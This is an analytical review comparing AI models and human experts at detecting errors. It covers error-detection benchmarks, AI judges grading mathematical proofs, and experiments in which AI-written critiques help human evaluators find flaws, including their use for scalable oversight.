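Recchia and colleagues conclude that frontier models already perform at or above their conservative estimates of expert performance on most of the datasets. The figures support this if we take the best of the five models on each dataset, but no single model matched the experts on every dataset. The small reasoning model o3-mini matched the surgery panel but got only 71.8% of the legal sentences right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the legal expert but got 86.9% of the programs right, against the programmer's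 98.4%.

The models' biggest lead is in medicine, where the expert baseline is weakest. The clinicians accepted 92% of the sound answers but caught only 44% of the flawed ones. Rejecting every answer would have been right 72% of the time. The labels follow the answer key of an American exam, but many of the clinicians who annotated the dataset were based in the UK. These annotators chose the key's answer on only 51% to 59% of the full set of questions, even though they could search online and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. Some of the models' advantage may therefore come from better predicting the answers American examiners expect.

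The programming baseline measures how well two annotators agreed, so Recchia and colleagues call it a lower bound on expert performance. For law, surgery and Lojban, the scored experts had not set the labels, so their scores are closer to a real test of skill. However, the researchers kept only sentences on which the labellers agreed, which tends to raise human scores. In the 20 surgery arguments, the two labellers agreed on 82.4% of sentences, and the outside panel matched 91.1% of the labels on the sentences that remained.

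Lojban is the clearest case of an expert outperforming the models, and the expert's advantage was in recognizing correct sentences. The expert accepted 99% of them, compared with 70% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model caught more of the flawed sentences, 92% to the expert's 87%, so it was the better evaluator for someone who mainly wants to avoid missing errors. However, the expert's figures cover only 181 sentences, while the model's cover nearly a thousand.

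The main charts in the paper can hide this kind of difference. They report F1 with correct solutions as the positive class, so "recall" means the share of correct solutions accepted. The share of flaws caught appears separately, as specificity. *MathDebugger* (2025), a benchmark of errors in mathematical data, uses the same convention and warns that it can obscure errors when the two classes are unequal in size. On the surgery sentences that the panel judged, an evaluator that accepted everything would catch no errors and still have an F1 of 87.

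For the science and mathematics datasets, Recchia and colleagues could not afford more experts, so they used a model instead. They gave it the correct and the flawed solution, labelled as such, and asked it to describe the first error. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to the text, but o3-mini according to a figure caption. Because it had information that the evaluators lacked, its scores of 73.8% and 92.6% cannot serve as scores for human experts.

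### A right verdict and a named error

Evaluators were usually better at rejecting a flawed solution than at naming what was wrong with it. The difference was large on GPQA Diamond Plus:

| Model | Flawed solutions rejected | Correct solutions rejected | First error named |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.8% | 44.5% | 61.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1% | 41.9% | 65.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8% | 62.3% | 53.4% |
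| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 34.1% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 45.8% | 31.4% |

An evaluator that only has to judge whether a solution is correct can be right by luck, or can catch flawed solutions by rejecting almost everything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected nearly all the flawed solutions, but it also rejected most of the correct ones. An evaluator can also work out the answer independently and reject any solution that reaches a different one, without finding the faulty step. To identify the error, it has to find the step where the reasoning fails and explain why.

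Checking the final answer does not reveal the error when an argument reaches the right conclusion by faulty reasoning. Recchia and colleagues collected 314 arguments of this kind about the Python programs. The best model, o3-mini, named the error in 23.6% of them, compared with 59.9% on the set that included arguments with the wrong conclusion. The human score of 26.4% means little because in most cases only one of the two annotators had noticed a flaw. The researchers used that person's comments as the reference for scoring the other annotator, who had usually found nothing.

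*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tests models on pairs of clinical notes that differ by one sentence. A model has to flag the note with the error and clear the other, so it can't succeed by habitually giving the same verdict. Many of the 15 models tested had adequate overall scores but failed to tell the paired notes apart. Models can also correctly judge an answer to be flawed but give the wrong reasons. Kamoi and colleagues often found this in open models' explanations of their verdicts on ReaLMistake, while the explanations from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were relatively good.

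Knowing that an answer is wrong is enough for some purposes, such as discarding it. But a developer who wants to correct the answer needs to know what is wrong with it, and so does a person who relies on an AI critic's comments. Recchia and colleagues add that a method of supervising models may not carry over to harder problems if its judges reject wrong answers without finding the actual error.

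In FindTheFlaws, a model judged whether each explanation mentioned the same errors as one expert's description. An evaluator that found a different but genuine error would fail. The baseline annotators rejected 92% of the flawed Python arguments, but their explanations matched the expert's only 60% of the time. Some annotators may have rejected an argument for a bad reason, but others probably described another flaw or described the same one differently. A score of about 60% may therefore be close to the highest a model can get on this test.

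The grader could also have favoured Claude models. The paper calls it Claude 3.5 Sonnet but gives the identifier of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and both were tested. On the legal sentences, according to this grader, the two Claude models named 80% and 82% of the errors, the human expert 59% and o3-mini 46%. Claude models may read legal arguments well, or the grader may prefer descriptions phrased like its own. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the grader could favour certain styles. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors inserted into scientific papers, similarly uses the model that inserted the errors to judge whether other models have found them.

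### Did models catch up within a year?

ReaLMistake and FindTheFlaws share no answers or tested models, so the difference between their results cannot measure progress directly. Much of that difference comes from how hard the tasks were for people. ReaLMistake excludes questions that need expert knowledge, because its annotators had to be able to check the answers reliably, whereas FindTheFlaws was designed to include such questions. People would have scored lower on the medical questions in FindTheFlaws than on ReaLMistake even if no model had improved.

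Results within FindTheFlaws are better evidence of progress. Every buggy program in Python650 is one that a March 2023 version of GPT-4 failed to recognise as flawed. GPT-4o caught 58% of these bugs and o3-mini caught 98%, the same share as the human programmer. Selecting bugs that the older GPT-4 missed accounts for some of the gain, since that model would probably catch a few of them on a second attempt, but it can hardly account for a rise to 98%.

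Models became much better at spotting bugs in short programs between 2023 and early 2025, and the best one matched the hired programmers. This doesn't show whether models also closed the gap on ReaLMistake, where the errors are carelessly checked claims and unmet requirements. Running newer models on the 210 answers that people judged would test this directly. The experts' lead in Lojban may also have shrunk, since the newest model in that comparison dates from February 2025.

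### Doctors and financial reviewers

People also scored higher than models on two other benchmarks that measured both, though the models tested are now old. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or with one planted error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug. Two doctors judged 569 of the 925 test notes, and the models judged all of them.

| Evaluator | Whether the note has an error | Which sentence is wrong |
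|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 79.6% | 65.9% |
| Second doctor | 71.6% | 66.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 65.6% |

The paper concludes that doctors still outperform models. The first doctor had a substantial lead over the model on the yes-or-no question, but the second doctor's lead was within the margin of error. When the evaluators also had to identify the wrong sentence, both doctors and the model scored about the same. The doctors' scores on the yes-or-no question differed by eight points, so if the benchmark had included only one doctor, the measured gap between doctor and model would have depended heavily on which one.

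*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested error detection in 973 Chinese financial documents, including research reports and contracts. Finance experts supplied examples of common mistakes, GPT-4o used them to plant 4,123 errors, and five experts checked the results. Evaluators had to quote the faulty sentence and classify the error. People scored an overall F1 of 63.6, and GPT-4o, the best model tested, scored 48.3.

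| Type of error | People, precision | People, recall | GPT-4o, precision | GPT-4o, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, such as an impossible date | 83.3% | 60.6% | 39.2% | 78.8% |
| Financial knowledge, such as a misused term | 85.0% | 44.7% | 43.2% | 52.4% |
| Financial reasoning, such as conflicting figures | 84.6% | 44.0% | 28.4% | 57.4% |

People scored higher because they raised few false alarms. They missed about half the errors and found fewer than GPT-4o in every category, but most of the errors GPT-4o reported were not errors. For example, it flagged "2025" as an impossible date in a sentence about a company's first-quarter report for that year. The human recall figures correspond to 20 of 33, 17 of 38 and 11 of 25 errors, so people may have been tested on as few as 96 of the 4,123 errors. The paper appeared in August 2026, but He and colleagues ran the GPT models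 in May 2025, so their results are weak evidence of how people compare with current models.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI systems that review scientific papers, and every system did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions inserted by a model. An inserted sentence may fit badly with the text around it, which an evaluator can notice without understanding the subject. The scores on MEDEC and on the financial documents may therefore be higher than the same evaluators would get on natural errors. The gap between people and models could be wider or narrower on natural errors, depending on which of them relies more on such clues.

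## Grading AI-written mathematical proofs

Mathematical proofs are a hard test of error detection because one bad step can invalidate pages of otherwise sound reasoning. Software such as Lean can check a proof with certainty, but only if the proof is written in a formal language. Models mostly write proofs in ordinary prose, so a person or an AI judge has to check them.

A correct final answer can rest on faulty reasoning, as with the Python arguments in FindTheFlaws. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions that reached the right answer to competition problems. Counting only the answers with a valid proof cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and that of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, by almost 30%. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem.

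### The Open Proof Corpus

The corpus contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 problems. Most of the problems come from high-school competitions and about 16% come from undergraduate ones. None are research-level. Thirteen judges graded the proofs over four weeks. Each had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stages of selection for it.

The judges marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave a short reason. A proof counted as correct if it would have earned at least 5 of the 7 points available at an olympiad, so one with a small slip in calculation could still pass. Judges had to mark a proof incorrect if it called a non-obvious step trivial or generalised from a pattern without proving it. They saw the official solution where there was one. They labelled 43% of the proofs correct, and a second judge graded about 10% of the corpus.

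The researchers held back 292 proofs to test AI judges, and 36% of these proofs were correct. Each model received the problem, the proof and much the same grading rules as the human graders. A later revision of the paper added GPT-5 and Grok 4.

| Judge | Match with the label, one pass | Match with the label, majority of five passes |
|---|---|---|
| Second human judge (on a different set of proofs) | 90.4% | – |
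| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| OPC-R1-8B | 83.8% | 88.1% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

A grader that failed every proof would have scored 64%, more than GPT-4.1 scored. OPC-R1-8B, a small open model, scored 70.7% before the researchers trained it on other proofs from the corpus. Some of the gain from training may come from learning these particular judges' habits, since on proofs from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, its score rose only from 72.1% to 75.0%.

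The models did not have the official solutions, but this probably had little effect on their accuracy. When the researchers supplied the solutions in a separate run, each model's accuracy changed by less than five points, and GPT-5's hardly changed.

Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 grades proofs about as well as people do, though this applies mainly to high-school problems. On 560 proofs from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, GPT-5 matched 83.6% of the labels in one pass, but the paper gives no separate human figure for undergraduate problems.

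### From agreement to accuracy

The paper calls the 90.4% in the table a human baseline, but it measures agreement between two judges who graded the same proof.

To estimate how often a single judge is right, Dekoninck and colleagues assume that every judge is wrong on the same proportion *p* of proofs and that two judges' mistakes are independent. Two judges then agree in two cases. Both are right, with probability (1 − *p*)², or both are wrong, with probability *p*². This gives

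0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²

which simplifies to *p*² − *p* + 0.048 = 0. The smaller solution is *p* ≈ 0.051. (The other, 0.949, would mean that the judges were nearly always wrong.) On these assumptions a single judge is right about 95% of the time.

GPT-5's score needs the same correction, because it too measures agreement with a fallible judge. Suppose that each test label came from one judge, and that GPT-5 is wrong on a proportion *q* of proofs, independently of that judge. A perfect AI judge would match only about 95% of the labels, since the other 5% are wrong. GPT-5 matches a label when both are right or both are wrong:

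0.908 = (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) + *pq*

If a human judge is wrong on 5.1% of proofs (*p* = 0.051), GPT-5's majority verdict would be wrong on about 4.6% (*q* ≈ 0.046). A single pass by GPT-5 would be wrong on about 6.3%.

These estimates are too rough to show which is better. The margin of error is 2.6 points on the human figure and 3.3 points on GPT-5's. Even if *p* were known exactly, GPT-5's true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%.

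The assumptions are also doubtful. The researchers measured the human figure on every proof in the corpus that two judges had graded, rather than on the 292 test proofs. The test proofs came from only one of the corpus's four subsets, and a smaller share of them were correct. This contradicts the researchers' claim that they drew the test proofs uniformly from the corpus, which was their reason for thinking the difference matters little. Pairs of judges also graded many proofs during a pilot phase, when the instructions were still changing, which may have lowered their agreement.

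Some of the test labels may come from two graders instead of one. If that made a tenth of the labels free of mistakes, GPT-5's implied error rate would rise only from 4.6% to about 5.1%.

Shared mistakes could change the result much more. Most disagreements arose because one judge missed an error, and another careful reader may well miss the same one. Suppose every judge, including GPT-5, misses the same flaw on 5% of the proofs. Agreement of 90.4% and 90.8% would then imply that both people and GPT-5 are wrong on about 10% of proofs, twice the original estimate. Only slower, more careful grading of some of the same proofs could show how common shared mistakes are.

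A single error rate also doesn't show how many mistakes were overlooked flaws and how many were sound proofs marked as flawed. If every human mistake were an overlooked flaw, the same figures would mean that a judge misses about 8% of flawed proofs and never marks a sound one as flawed.

### The judges' own AI help

Most of the corpus's labels come from judges who had AI help. After the judges had graded several hundred proofs, the researchers added an AI critic to the grading page, using o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. The critic summarised each proof in a few sentences and listed up to four possible problems, most serious first, each with its location and a short explanation. The researchers told it to flag anything it was unsure about and to give no grade or verdict.

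Judges reported that the lists made them considerably faster and more accurate at finding errors. This is only their impression, but it is plausible because checking a suspected gap is often quicker than finding it.

The researchers worried that the lists might bias the judges towards o4-mini's opinion, so they compared how often the judges' verdicts matched o4-mini's before and after the lists appeared. They found no significant difference and concluded that the lists had introduced no bias.

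But agreement can stay the same while judging gets better or worse. Suppose a judge and o4-mini agree on 82 of 100 proofs. The judge grades six proofs wrongly, and o4-mini also gets two of those wrong. If the list helps the judge correct those two and two of the other four, the judge's mistakes fall from six to two. Agreement stays at 82 because the two corrections that create disagreement with o4-mini offset the two that create agreement. If the list instead leads the judge to make two more of o4-mini's mistakes and to miss flaws in two other proofs that o4-mini grades correctly, the judge's mistakes rise from six to ten, with agreement still at 82.

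The comparison was also a weak test of bias. The first period had only several hundred proofs, so a shift of three or four points could easily have gone unnoticed. The mix of proofs also changed, because the researchers added harder problems when models did well on the early ones and replaced one of the generators partway through. They could have tested for bias better by hiding the list for a random half of the proofs and comparing both sets of verdicts with a careful third reading.

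Two judges who read the same list may both accept a false problem it raises, or both check a step less carefully because it isn't listed. This makes their mistakes less independent, so the estimated 5% human error rate is more likely to be too low.

### Judging a model's own proofs

Four of the models in the corpus both wrote and judged proofs, and three were less accurate at judging their own proofs than other models'. The averages below come from the paper's scores for each pairing of judge and generator.

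| Model | Its accuracy on its own proofs | Its average accuracy on the other three models' proofs | The other three judges' average accuracy on its proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 86.4% | 84.3% |
| o4-mini | 81.3% | 84.7% | 84.6% |
| o3 | 76.9% | 86.2% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.4% | 80.3% | 84.2% |

The last column is nearly the same for all four models, so none of them wrote proofs that were unusually hard to grade. Each figure in the first column has a margin of error of about five points. Only the gaps for o3 and Gemini are too large to be due to chance.

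Dekoninck and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to recognise their own mistakes, but a model could also lose accuracy by rejecting its own sound proofs. Other work points towards leniency. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tend to accept wrong solutions when they check their own work or that of another model in the same family. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking themselves and the most from a checker of a different family. A model checking its own proof may well repeat the reasoning mistake it made when writing it.

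In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking proofs step by step, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own answers than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's answers, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to find. Both models found errors most easily in Claude Sonnet 4's answers, which is consistent with evaluator lag, since Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three.

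A model's judgment of its own proofs can still be useful. When o4-mini graded several of its own proofs for each problem and the researchers kept one it rated highly, the share of correct proofs rose from 26% to 36%. When it instead compared the proofs in pairs and the researchers kept the overall winner, the share reached 47%. Choosing the better of two proofs may be easier for a model than deciding whether one proof is correct.

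### Cheaper judges for olympiad proofs

Newer studies have tested stronger judges and much cheaper ones. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The judges had no reference solution and had to accept or reject olympiad proofs that experts had graded. The researchers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

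The scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models scored lower mainly because they accepted flawed proofs. Sometimes they repeated a faulty step and approved it, and sometimes they filled a gap with their own argument and passed the proof as if it had included that argument.

The instructions given to the AI grader mattered more than the choice of model. A prompt that required strict step-by-step checking cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points, because the model then rejected many sound proofs. Naik and colleagues got better results by running a small model 12 times with eight different prompts and accepting a proof only if it passed at least eight runs. On one of the three sets of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2%.

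In Grayzel (2026), *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, the judges also saw a reference solution, and the best cheap models did about as well as more expensive ones. The study used 200 expert-graded olympiad proofs from IMO-GradingBench and counted 6 or 7 points out of 7 as a pass.

| Judge | Agreement with the human pass or fail | Cost of 200 gradings |
|---|---|---|
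| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (default setting) | 84.0% | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | $0.71 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | – |

The sample is too small to rank the top four, and GPT-OSS-120B averaged only 85.1% over four runs. But the two best cheap judges were at most slightly worse than the expensive ones.

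Grayzel could trade one kind of mistake for another by combining the three cheap judges. On the full set of 1,000 proofs, a majority vote passed 91.2% of the proofs that people had passed, but people had failed about a quarter of the proofs it passed. Requiring all three judges to pass a proof cut that share to about one in seven, but passed only 77.7% of the proofs that people had passed.

Grayzel stresses that agreeing with human grades is not the same as verifying a proof. The study has no second human grader, but as a rough check on the labels, GPT-5.5 regraded 40 of the 121 proofs on which the strict rule and the human grader disagreed, without seeing either verdict. It agreed with the human on 22 and with the cheap judges on 18. If GPT-5.5 were always right, about 6% of the 1,000 human labels would be wrong, close to the 5% estimated for the Open Proof Corpus. But GPT-5.5 can also be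 wrong, and its decisions often depended on convention, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

### University-level proofs

AI judges do worse on more advanced mathematics, mostly because they are too lenient. For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading proofs at upper-undergraduate and early graduate level. Two experts graded each problem's proofs where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, so it must have passed at least about 70% of the proofs that the experts failed. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, was also too lenient, by up to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

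Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tested newer judges on 888 expert-labelled proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. They also checked whether each judge's explanation matched the experts' account of what was wrong.

| Judge | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected with an adequate explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
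| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

On olympiad problems, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the expensive judges when it had a reference solution, but it accepted most of the flawed proofs here. Models that were good at writing proofs were not always good at judging them. Claude Opus 4.8 was second-best at proving the undergraduate problems, yet it rejected a smaller share of flawed proofs than any other judge. As on FindTheFlaws, judges often rejected a flawed answer without correctly explaining what was wrong with it.

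These scores would probably be higher on an ordinary collection of proofs, because Kong and colleagues deliberately selected proofs that are hard for AI judges. They had a model check each proof several times and kept the ones on which its verdicts varied. They report no score for a human who had not set the labels, so we don't know how many of these flaws an expert reading alone would miss.

### Partial credit

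Two studies compare AI judges with people, and in both, the people agreed more closely with one another than with the models. Graders had to award from 0 to 7 points, which is harder than marking a proof pass or fail.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had five experts grade 435 proofs by models. More than one expert graded 41% of the proofs, and their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The best single-pass AI judge, o3, came within one point of the expert score 76.5% of the time when given an official solution and a marking scheme, which lists the steps that earn points. With neither, it did so 49.5% of the time and scored proofs almost a point too high on average. Partial credit depends on what the marking scheme rewards, which may explain why these materials helped here but made little difference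 to the yes-or-no verdicts in the Open Proof Corpus.

The comparison may even favor the model. The model had to match final scores that the experts settled on after discussing their disagreements, whereas the 87.5% compares individual experts' scores with one another. The final scores should contain fewer individual slips than one person's first attempt. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that a similar mismatch could account for AI judges' apparent lead over people on questions about culture. The judges seemed to do better when they were compared with the average of three people but the people were compared only with each other. This lead disappeared when both were compared with the same standard.

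For the most recent comparison, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote 48 flawed solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with errors designed to lose particular points. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical grades and about 0 for chance, and penalises large differences much more than small ones. Two experts reached 0.76, although they gave the same grade only 58% of the time. None of the 14 models in the main comparison reached 0.70, even with the official solution and marking scheme. The best score without these materials was 0.53.

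A more elaborate method helped some models. The model wrote a case for awarding each possible grade, then repeatedly rated how fair the cases were, spending more effort on the promising grades. This raised Gemini 3 Pro from 0.45 to 0.63, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at the 0.66 it had already reached with a good prompt and a majority vote. The gap between 0.66 and the experts' 0.76 could be partly chance, because there were only 48 solutions.

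## The first experiments with critique assistance: summaries and factual answers

The judges for the Open Proof Corpus thought that an AI critic's list of possible problems made them faster and more accurate, but no control group graded the same proofs without the list. The experiment that introduced this kind of help did have a control group. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model at OpenAI to criticise summaries and showed its comments to people looking for flaws. People who saw the comments reported about 50% more flaws than people who didn't.

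The method assumes that checking a flaw is easier than finding it. If so, people who cannot fully evaluate an answer may still be able to evaluate a criticism of it. They could then train an AI critic by judging its criticisms, and use it to help them judge answers. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight, meaning supervision that should keep working when models become better than people at the task.

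### How the critic learned

The task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In one example, the summary described a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

Paid labellers wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries for about 2,000 stories, encyclopedia entries and web articles. The researchers trained a model to imitate these summaries. The labellers then wrote more than 15,000 critiques of the model's summaries for the next round of training. Finally, they made nearly 42,000 judgments about whether the model's critiques were valid and helpful.

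The finished model could write a summary, estimate whether a summary had any flaw, write a critique, and predict whether people would find that critique helpful. Because one model did all of these tasks, the critic had the same knowledge as the generator. But the model had only learned to imitate people, so it was unlikely to raise a problem that no labeller would have raised.

### What people found with its help

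Each question had three summaries. The model wrote one, a person wrote another honestly, and the same person wrote the third with a serious flaw hidden in it. Six labellers looked for flaws in these summaries. For each summary, one labeller worked unaided and another saw AI critiques. All six had no time limit and could read as much of the passage as they needed. Those with help saw up to eight critiques, ranked by predicted helpfulness, and could copy any of them with a click and edit it.

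On the model's own summaries, unaided labellers found something to criticise 54% of the time and assisted labellers 78% of the time. With assistance, the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7, and the time taken changed little. Most of the extra criticisms were about minor flaws or missing information, though assisted labellers also found more of the serious flaws.

Labellers could have listed more criticisms simply because they accepted bad suggestions, and they reworded only 15% of the critiques they copied. To check, the researchers used the summaries with a planted flaw. The person who had planted the flaw judged whether the other labellers had found it and whether their other criticisms were valid.

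| Summaries with a planted flaw | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws that labellers found | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Recall rose by 18 points, about two and a half times the standard error of the difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. Precision hardly changed, but labellers made more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Even with help, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

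The experiment shows that labellers did better with the model's critiques than without them. It cannot show whether they also did better than the model alone, because the researchers did not score the model's eight critiques separately. Most of the assisted labellers' criticisms came straight from the model. The labellers may have contributed mainly by rejecting its bad suggestions, or they may have passed over some good ones.

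Saunders and colleagues also compared models of five different strengths. The stronger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault. Labellers found no flaws in more than 30% of the best model's summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest model's. The stronger models were still better at criticising their own work. The researchers saw no strong reason to think this was a fundamental trend, and did not know whether it would hold if both the generator and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

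### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

An AI critic can only help people with the flaws it describes. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared how well the same model could write good summaries, tell good summaries from bad ones, and say what was wrong with the bad ones.

They compared the three abilities by the quality of the summaries each one yields. For writing, they took the average quality of a single summary. For telling good from bad, the model wrote two summaries and kept the one it rated less likely to be flawed. For stating flaws, the model wrote two summaries and a critique of each, a person judged how serious each critique was, and they kept the summary with the less serious critique.

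Choosing summaries by the model's critiques worked less well than choosing by the model's own yes-or-no estimate. The two should work equally well if the model can explain every flaw it detects. The gap was about the same for small and large models. Showing the person eight critiques of each summary instead of one improved the choices, but they still seemed worse than those based on the model's estimate.

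The researchers conclude that even large models may detect flaws that they do not or cannot state. They also raise another possible explanation, that a model might recognise the writing style of a labeller whose summaries are often weak and mark a summary down without detecting any flaw in it.

The gap also varied by task. On logic puzzles, the model was again better at detecting wrong answers than at explaining them. On addition and reading-comprehension questions, choosing answers by critique worked better than choosing them by the model's yes-or-no estimates. This may be partly because a program with the right answers threw out false critiques, while nothing corrected the estimates.

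Much stronger models still have trouble explaining what is wrong. In FindTheFlaws, o3-mini rejected nearly all the flawed science solutions but often failed to name the first error. It may have rejected some solutions without noticing a specific flaw.

### Choosing the better of two answers

Before settling on the search for flaws, Saunders and colleagues tried using critiques to help people choose the better of two answers, the usual task in RLHF. They report the attempt briefly in an appendix. They used the combined choice of five unaided people as the standard and tested whether one person with critiques matched it more often than one person without.

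Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, while the improvements from model-written critiques were too small to distinguish from noise. Comparisons became faster, but measuring any effect on accuracy took so much labelling that the researchers stopped the experiment.

The model's critiques may still have helped a little with comparisons, because a small gain is hard to detect. Labellers agreed with one another on about 75% of comparisons. If every pair were equally hard and people's choices were independent, one unaided person would match the majority of five others about 84% of the time. For a 3-point gain to be two standard errors above zero, the researchers would need more than 1,000 pairs with help and as many without, and five more people to judge each pair and set the standard. By the same rule, about 55 summaries with help and 55 without are enough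 to detect the 18-point gain on planted flaws.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller gain when people choose between two answers. Each new flaw adds to a list of flaws, but it changes a person's preference only if it is serious enough to make the other answer seem better. Many of the problems that the critic helped people find were minor. The preference also stays the same if the critic lowers a person's opinion of both answers equally.

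The standard could also have hidden a real improvement. Unaided labellers found only 27% of the planted flaws, so a majority of five searching independently would notice a flaw only about 13% of the time. An assisted person who noticed the flaw and preferred the other answer would often count as wrong. The problem would be smaller for ordinary answers, because their flaws are less carefully hidden.

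But human-written critiques did show a benefit by the same standard, so the standard cannot be the whole explanation. The model's critiques were also worse. In a separate test, labellers found them helpful substantially less often than human-written ones. Human-written critiques may have had a further advantage under this standard, because they mention what other people notice and so could bring someone closer to the majority whether or not the majority is right.

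Two other results suggest that critiques were a poor guide to which summary was better. When labellers ranked critiques by helpfulness, they agreed with one another about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared answers. This casts doubt on the assumption that criticisms are easier to judge than the work itself, at least for summaries, which people could evaluate in about ten minutes. The researchers also had the model choose between honest and deliberately misleading summaries without human help. It was less accurate when it relied on the predicted helpfulness of its critiques than when it relied on its direct estimate of whether each summary was flawed. The researchers suspect that nitpicks received higher helpfulness scores than serious problems.

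### Answers about climate change

In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) applied the method to factual answers and gave the critic evidence to quote. They hired 32 raters, all with at least an undergraduate degree involving climate or environmental studies, and three of them rated each answer. The raters could look up a specific point but were told not to do extensive research.

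The raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Four concerned presentation, such as clarity and tone. The other four concerned content: accuracy, specificity, completeness and whether the answer conveyed scientific uncertainty. GPT-4 served as the critic and wrote a comment on each quality. For the content qualities, it first picked out the answer's main claims, named a relevant Wikipedia article and selected paragraphs from it. If it found fault with the answer, it had to quote from those paragraphs.

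Nobody had a list of which issues were real in ordinary answers, so the researchers wrote 30 question-answer pairs, each with one known issue from the rating form, such as reliance on anecdotal evidence. They measured how many of the 30 issues the raters identified.

| Raters who identified the issue | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three | 83% | 93% |
| At least two of three | 60% | 77% |
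| All three | 33% | 43% |

The increase from 60% to 77% agrees with the earlier finding on planted flaws, but it comes from only five more successes, 23 instead of 18. Even if critiques turned five misses into successes and no successes into misses, a split that uneven would arise by chance about one time in 16. Every example contained an issue, so the test measured recall but not how often critiques lead people to fault a sound answer.

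#### Raters who had used the critic before

In a separate experiment, Bulian and colleagues compared how three groups of raters rated GPT-4's answers to 300 climate questions. The first group saw critiques of the answers. The second saw none but had worked with critiques of other answers in earlier studies, and the third had never seen any critiques.

| Average rating of GPT-4's answers | Never had critiques | Had them before, but not now | Has critiques now |
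|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.49 | 3.86 | 3.67 |
| Specificity | 4.41 | 3.43 | 3.13 |
| Completeness | 4.32 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Uncertainty | 3.38 | 2.78 | 2.21 |

The number of issues raters reported followed the same pattern, with the previously exposed group in the middle. The researchers take this as a sign that people learn from the critiques and remain better at spotting issues without them. The previously exposed raters gave slightly higher marks for style and clarity than raters who had never seen a critique, so exposure did not simply make people harsher about everything.

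They may have learned the critic's standards rather than how to recognise real problems. No one established which complaints about these 300 answers were justified, and GPT-4's instructions were to express disagreement unless it fully agreed that the answer met the standard. In one example from the paper, the question is how much cows contribute to climate change. The answer gives livestock's share of greenhouse gas emissions, and the critic calls it incomplete for leaving out ways to reduce them, which were not part of the question.

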